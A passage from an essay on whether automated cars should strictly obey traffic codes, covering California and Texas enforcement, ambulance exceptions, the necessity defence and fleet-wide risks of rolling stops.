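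The record will still miss many violations, because an officer has to see them. Few officers watch empty junctions, so rolling stops will probably be under-represented, much as they are in owners' complaints. Companies must also report their mileage every quarter, which lets the DMV calculate notices per mile. But a rise in that rate could be due to police paying more attention to robotaxis rather than to more violations.

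A notice won't necessarily show whether a violation was copied from human drivers or came from a failure to learn. Neither the regulations nor NHTSA's questions to Tesla specifically mention the training recordings.

There is little public evidence of how police have used the notices. Speedway Media reported in August 2026 that California had started issuing them, but gave no example. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* mentions no citation for the Waymo that tried to pass highway patrol cars on 6 November. The DMV's freeway ban on Waymo in November is a much clearer use of its powers, though news reports don't connect it with any notice. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* says the DMV found an imminent hazard because Waymo cars kept entering construction zones after the company took corrective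 measures in May.

The ban stays in place until Waymo shows that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. An ordinary ticket would have closed the matter once Waymo paid it, whether or not the company changed the software.

### Texas and the owner's ticket

In Texas, police can issue a ticket or a warning to the owner of an automated driving system, as they could to a human driver. This is because section 545.453 of the state's Transportation Code treats the owner as the vehicle's operator for assessing compliance with traffic law, even if the owner is not in the car.

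Ticketing the owner treats companies and people more equally than California's notices do. It works best when the owner also controls the software, as a robotaxi company does. If private buyers owned such systems, they could be ticketed for a rolling stop they didn't choose and had no way to correct. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, points out in Popular Science that one company might develop the driving system, another install it and a third buy the cars.

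A Texas law passed in 2025 requires commercial operators of driverless vehicles to hold a state authorisation. The state can suspend this authorisation as well as issue tickets.

### The case for strict compliance

One argument for strict compliance, which means taking a lawful path whenever one exists, is democratic. An elected legislature decided that drivers must stop at stop signs, and a company that lets its cars roll through them replaces that decision with its own and profits from the time saved. Compliance is also easier for outsiders to check than good judgement. An automated car also needs less leniency than a person, since it doesn't get impatient or run late for work.

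Koopman gave a more technical reason when Tesla recalled its rolling-stop function in 2022. He told the Associated Press that all-way stops often protect children where there is no crossing guard, and that machine learning can fail to recognise what is in front of a car. A function that rolls only when the road is clear relies on the car to judge that correctly. A full stop gives the car more time to detect a child it missed at first.

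Opponents reply that legislatures write blunt rules because they expect police and courts to overlook harmless violations, so a car that obeyed every rule to the letter would be stricter than anyone intended. This argument is reasonable for some rules but weak for stop signs, where obeying takes a couple of seconds.

When an ambulance needs to pass an automated car waiting at a red light, strict compliance means different things under different codes. In Germany, the duty to clear the way supports moving forward. In Britain, under rule 219 of the Highway Code, drivers should let emergency vehicles pass while complying with all traffic signs, so the car should stay behind the line. California's section 21806 requires drivers to pull over to the right-hand edge of the road, clear of any intersection, and stop. A car with no room to do that can't comply, and entering the junction would also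 break the rule on red lights.

Safety is one argument for the British rule. Drivers on the crossing road have a green light and may not have heard the siren. A car that edges out in front of them could cause a crash that also blocks the ambulance. British ambulance crews sometimes switch off their sirens behind a queue at a red light so that they don't pressure anyone into crossing the line.

### Departures for listed reasons

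A compromise is to let the car break the code only for reasons a public body has approved in advance. In their first consultation, in 2018, the Law Commissions asked whether an automated car should be able to mount the pavement to avoid a collision, to let an emergency vehicle pass or to keep traffic flowing. They also asked whether it would be acceptable to program a car never to mount the pavement.

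Avoiding a collision and helping an ambulance are stronger reasons than keeping traffic flowing, because they protect people from harm, while smooth traffic is mostly a matter of convenience. A law can list a reason that isn't a good one, and companies would have an incentive to lobby for more exceptions based on convenience.

The Law Commissions also asked whether cars might exceed the speed limit within the tolerances that the police accept. British police guidance generally sets the threshold for a penalty at 10% plus 2 mph over the limit, or 35 mph in a 30 mph zone. That margin allows for imperfect speedometers and brief lapses. A fleet programmed to drive at 34 mph would in effect turn the tolerance into a new speed limit that no legislature had approved, and each car would carry about 28% more kinetic energy than at 30 mph.

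Engineers at Stanford have looked for a more principled way to decide when a car may depart from the code. In *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles* (2015), Chris Gerdes and Sarah Thornton distinguished constraints, which a car's planner may never break, from costs, which it weighs against each other. They suggested that collision avoidance could be treated as a constraint and many traffic laws as costs, so that a car could cross a double yellow line to get around an obstruction. Later Stanford work on "exceptional driving principles" examines which departures are justified when following the code would conflict with safety or other purposes of the law.

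Treating a law as a penalty in the planner's calculations makes departures possible, but it also lets the planner trade any violation against other goals. If the penalty for not stopping is low enough, the planner will roll through an empty junction to save time. A list of accepted reasons for departing from the law can prevent this, however much time the violation would save. A ranked rulebook has a similar effect when it puts traffic law above the schedule.

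Manas and colleagues describe early legal reasoning systems that used deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, to represent laws as duties that a driver is sometimes justified in breaking. A developer could use this idea to make a car log every departure from the code and the reason for it. A regulator could then check whether the car logged "ambulance behind" only when there was an ambulance behind it.

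A list of exceptions is workable for the ambulance case. The car may cross the line if it detects an emergency vehicle behind it, has no lawful way to make room and can see that the crossing is clear. It should move at walking pace and stop as soon as the ambulance can pass. The car must still stop at the empty stop sign unless the list also includes an exception for convenience.

A list of exceptions can't cover everything, and the car may misread the situation. Jacobs, in *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis*, describes a report that a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a shooting in Austin. An exception for ambulances helps only if the car recognises the ambulance and works out where it needs to go. A false detection would be worse than a missed one if it sent the car through a red light. California partly avoids this problem by requiring companies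 to direct their cars away from an area within two minutes of a request from emergency officials, and to have remote staff who can have a car moved.

### Driving as good drivers do

On the third view, an automated car should drive as a good human driver would, even where that breaks the code. Human judgement covers situations that nobody thought to list, and other road users already know roughly what to expect from human drivers. A car that drives this way may also avoid provoking the drivers behind it. One respondent to the British call for evidence warned that people might drive more aggressively around automated cars that were too cautious.

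Koopman supports a human benchmark, but not as permission to copy human violations. He and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, have argued that a "computer driver" should owe the same duty of care as a human one, and that its manufacturer should be liable for its negligence. Under that rule, if a robotaxi negligently hit a pedestrian, the manufacturer could not use the fleet's low average crash rate as a defence.

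American negligence law leaves little room for customary violations. In California, section 669 of the Evidence Code presumes that a person who broke a safety law was negligent if the violation caused the kind of harm the law was meant to prevent. A driver can rebut this presumption by showing that they acted as a prudent person "who desired to comply with the law" would have. A driver who edged across a red light to let an ambulance pass could make that argument, but one who rolled through a stop sign to save time could not, even if many other drivers do the same.

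Deciding who counts as a good driver is difficult. Many skilful and attentive people roll through stop signs they regard as unnecessary. If being a good driver only requires skill, the car may do the same. If it also requires obeying the law, as the respondents in Britain thought, the car has to stop, just as it would under strict compliance. Appealing to good drivers therefore can't settle whether rolling stops are acceptable, because people who disagree about rolling stops will also disagree about who the good drivers are.

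A developer faces the same choice when selecting drivers for training data. If the British draft principle on human data applies to training, the developer would have to choose drivers who obey the code.

### Necessity and convenience

The legal idea of necessity explains why the two cases feel so different. Necessity generally justifies breaking a rule if doing so prevents a greater harm than it causes and no lawful alternative would work. The details vary by jurisdiction, and not every court would accept the defence for a traffic offence.

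When an ambulance is on its way to a cardiac arrest, each minute without resuscitation and defibrillation lowers the patient's chance of survival by 7 to 10 percentage points, according to a commonly cited estimate. Half a minute behind a red light could therefore lower it by 3.5 to 5 points if nobody at the scene can help. Most ambulance journeys are less urgent, and the car can't distinguish between them, but a siren is a good reason for it to treat the delay as important.

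Crossing the line must also be the only way to make room, and the danger it creates must be small. If the car can squeeze towards the kerb, or the light is about to turn green, crossing is not necessary. If the car would have to pull out in front of fast traffic, the new danger could outweigh the benefit. Necessity therefore justifies some crossings on red, but not a general rule of driving through red lights whenever the car detects a siren.

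Rolling through an empty stop fails the necessity test because the only harm it prevents is a short delay, and stopping is a lawful alternative. If the roll does no harm, even its small benefit is an argument for changing the rule, or for not punishing people who break it, but it does not make the roll necessary. That argument also assumes that the junction really is empty, and the stop sign is there partly for the occasions when a driver wrongly believes so.

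If a driver is following so closely that a full stop would probably cause a crash, continuing slowly could be the safer choice as an emergency measure. But a car that can detect the driver behind can usually start braking earlier, so its developer could rarely claim that the car had no alternative.

### When a whole fleet breaks the rule

A company that programs its cars to roll through stop signs repeats the act far more often than an individual driver does. Suppose, for illustration, that one roll in 100 million injures somebody. A driver who rolls through ten stop signs a day would injure someone about once in 27,000 years, and could honestly regard the risk as negligible. A fleet that makes a million rolls a day would injure someone every 100 days on average. Its developer would know that people were going to be injured, though not who they would be.

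If each rolling stop saves two seconds, the fleet would also save its passengers about 556 hours a day. Governments weigh time against injuries when they set speed limits, and a legislature can at least claim to decide on behalf of both the people who gain the time and those who may be hurt. If the company made that trade itself, it and its passengers would get the time, while a pedestrian who never agreed to the exchange might be injured.

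One objection is that human drivers as a group make far more rolling stops than any automated fleet and cause correspondingly more injuries. If each rolling stop carries the same risk, one by an automated car seems no worse than one by a person. It may even be less dangerous, because the car's sensors cover every direction at once.

An automated car's departure from the code differs from a human driver's mainly because the developer can be asked to justify the total across its fleet. No human driver controls what all the others do, but a developer controls its fleet and has months to consider the decision, consult a regulator or ask for a change in the law. A company with a written policy lacks the excuse of a person who makes a split-second mistake. The same is true to some extent of a company that has measured the violations its cars copied from human drivers and left them in.

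Cars in a fleet also share software faults. Human drivers misjudge junctions for many unrelated reasons, but a software release that fails to detect people in dark coats would affect every car at once. A full stop provides some protection against such faults. However, a company can correct its whole fleet with one update, which nobody can do with human drivers.

In the ambulance case, however, the same considerations favour departing from the code. A company has time to work out in advance when crossing a red light is justified, test the policy in simulation and agree the conditions with the emergency services. The resulting policy could be better than a startled driver's reaction to a siren.

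### Changing the rule

If a rule is wrong, lawmakers can change it for everybody. For example, a traffic code could let drivers cross the stop line at walking pace to make way for an ambulance when the junction is clear and there is no other room. A strictly compliant car could then make way, and other drivers would know what to do too.

A road authority could replace some stop signs at empty junctions with yield signs, which let a driver continue without stopping if the way is clear. Britain already uses give-way markings at most minor junctions and keeps stop signs mainly for places with poor visibility. Low compliance, as at Hendrick's "unnecessary" sign, could help an authority find signs to review. It shouldn't be the only test, because drivers may not know the reason for a sign, such as a past crash or a school round the corner.

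American states have relaxed stopping rules before. Idaho has let cyclists treat stop signs as yield signs since 1982, but this is weak evidence about cars because a cyclist is slower and lighter and usually has a better view. A closer precedent is turning right at a red light, which most states legalised in the 1970s, partly to save fuel, though drivers still had to stop first. Preusser and colleagues (1982) found that collisions between right-turning vehicles and pedestrians rose by at least 40% in the places they examined. A change that looks like a harmless convenience can therefore be dangerous. Researchers could measure the effect in this case because the law changed openly and on a known date.

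A legislature could also limit the new rule to automated cars that meet certain conditions, perhaps like the seven that Tesla once wrote into its software. Regulators could then test how well a car detects pedestrians before allowing it to roll. But the permission would make sense only for cars that pedestrians and other drivers can recognise as automated.
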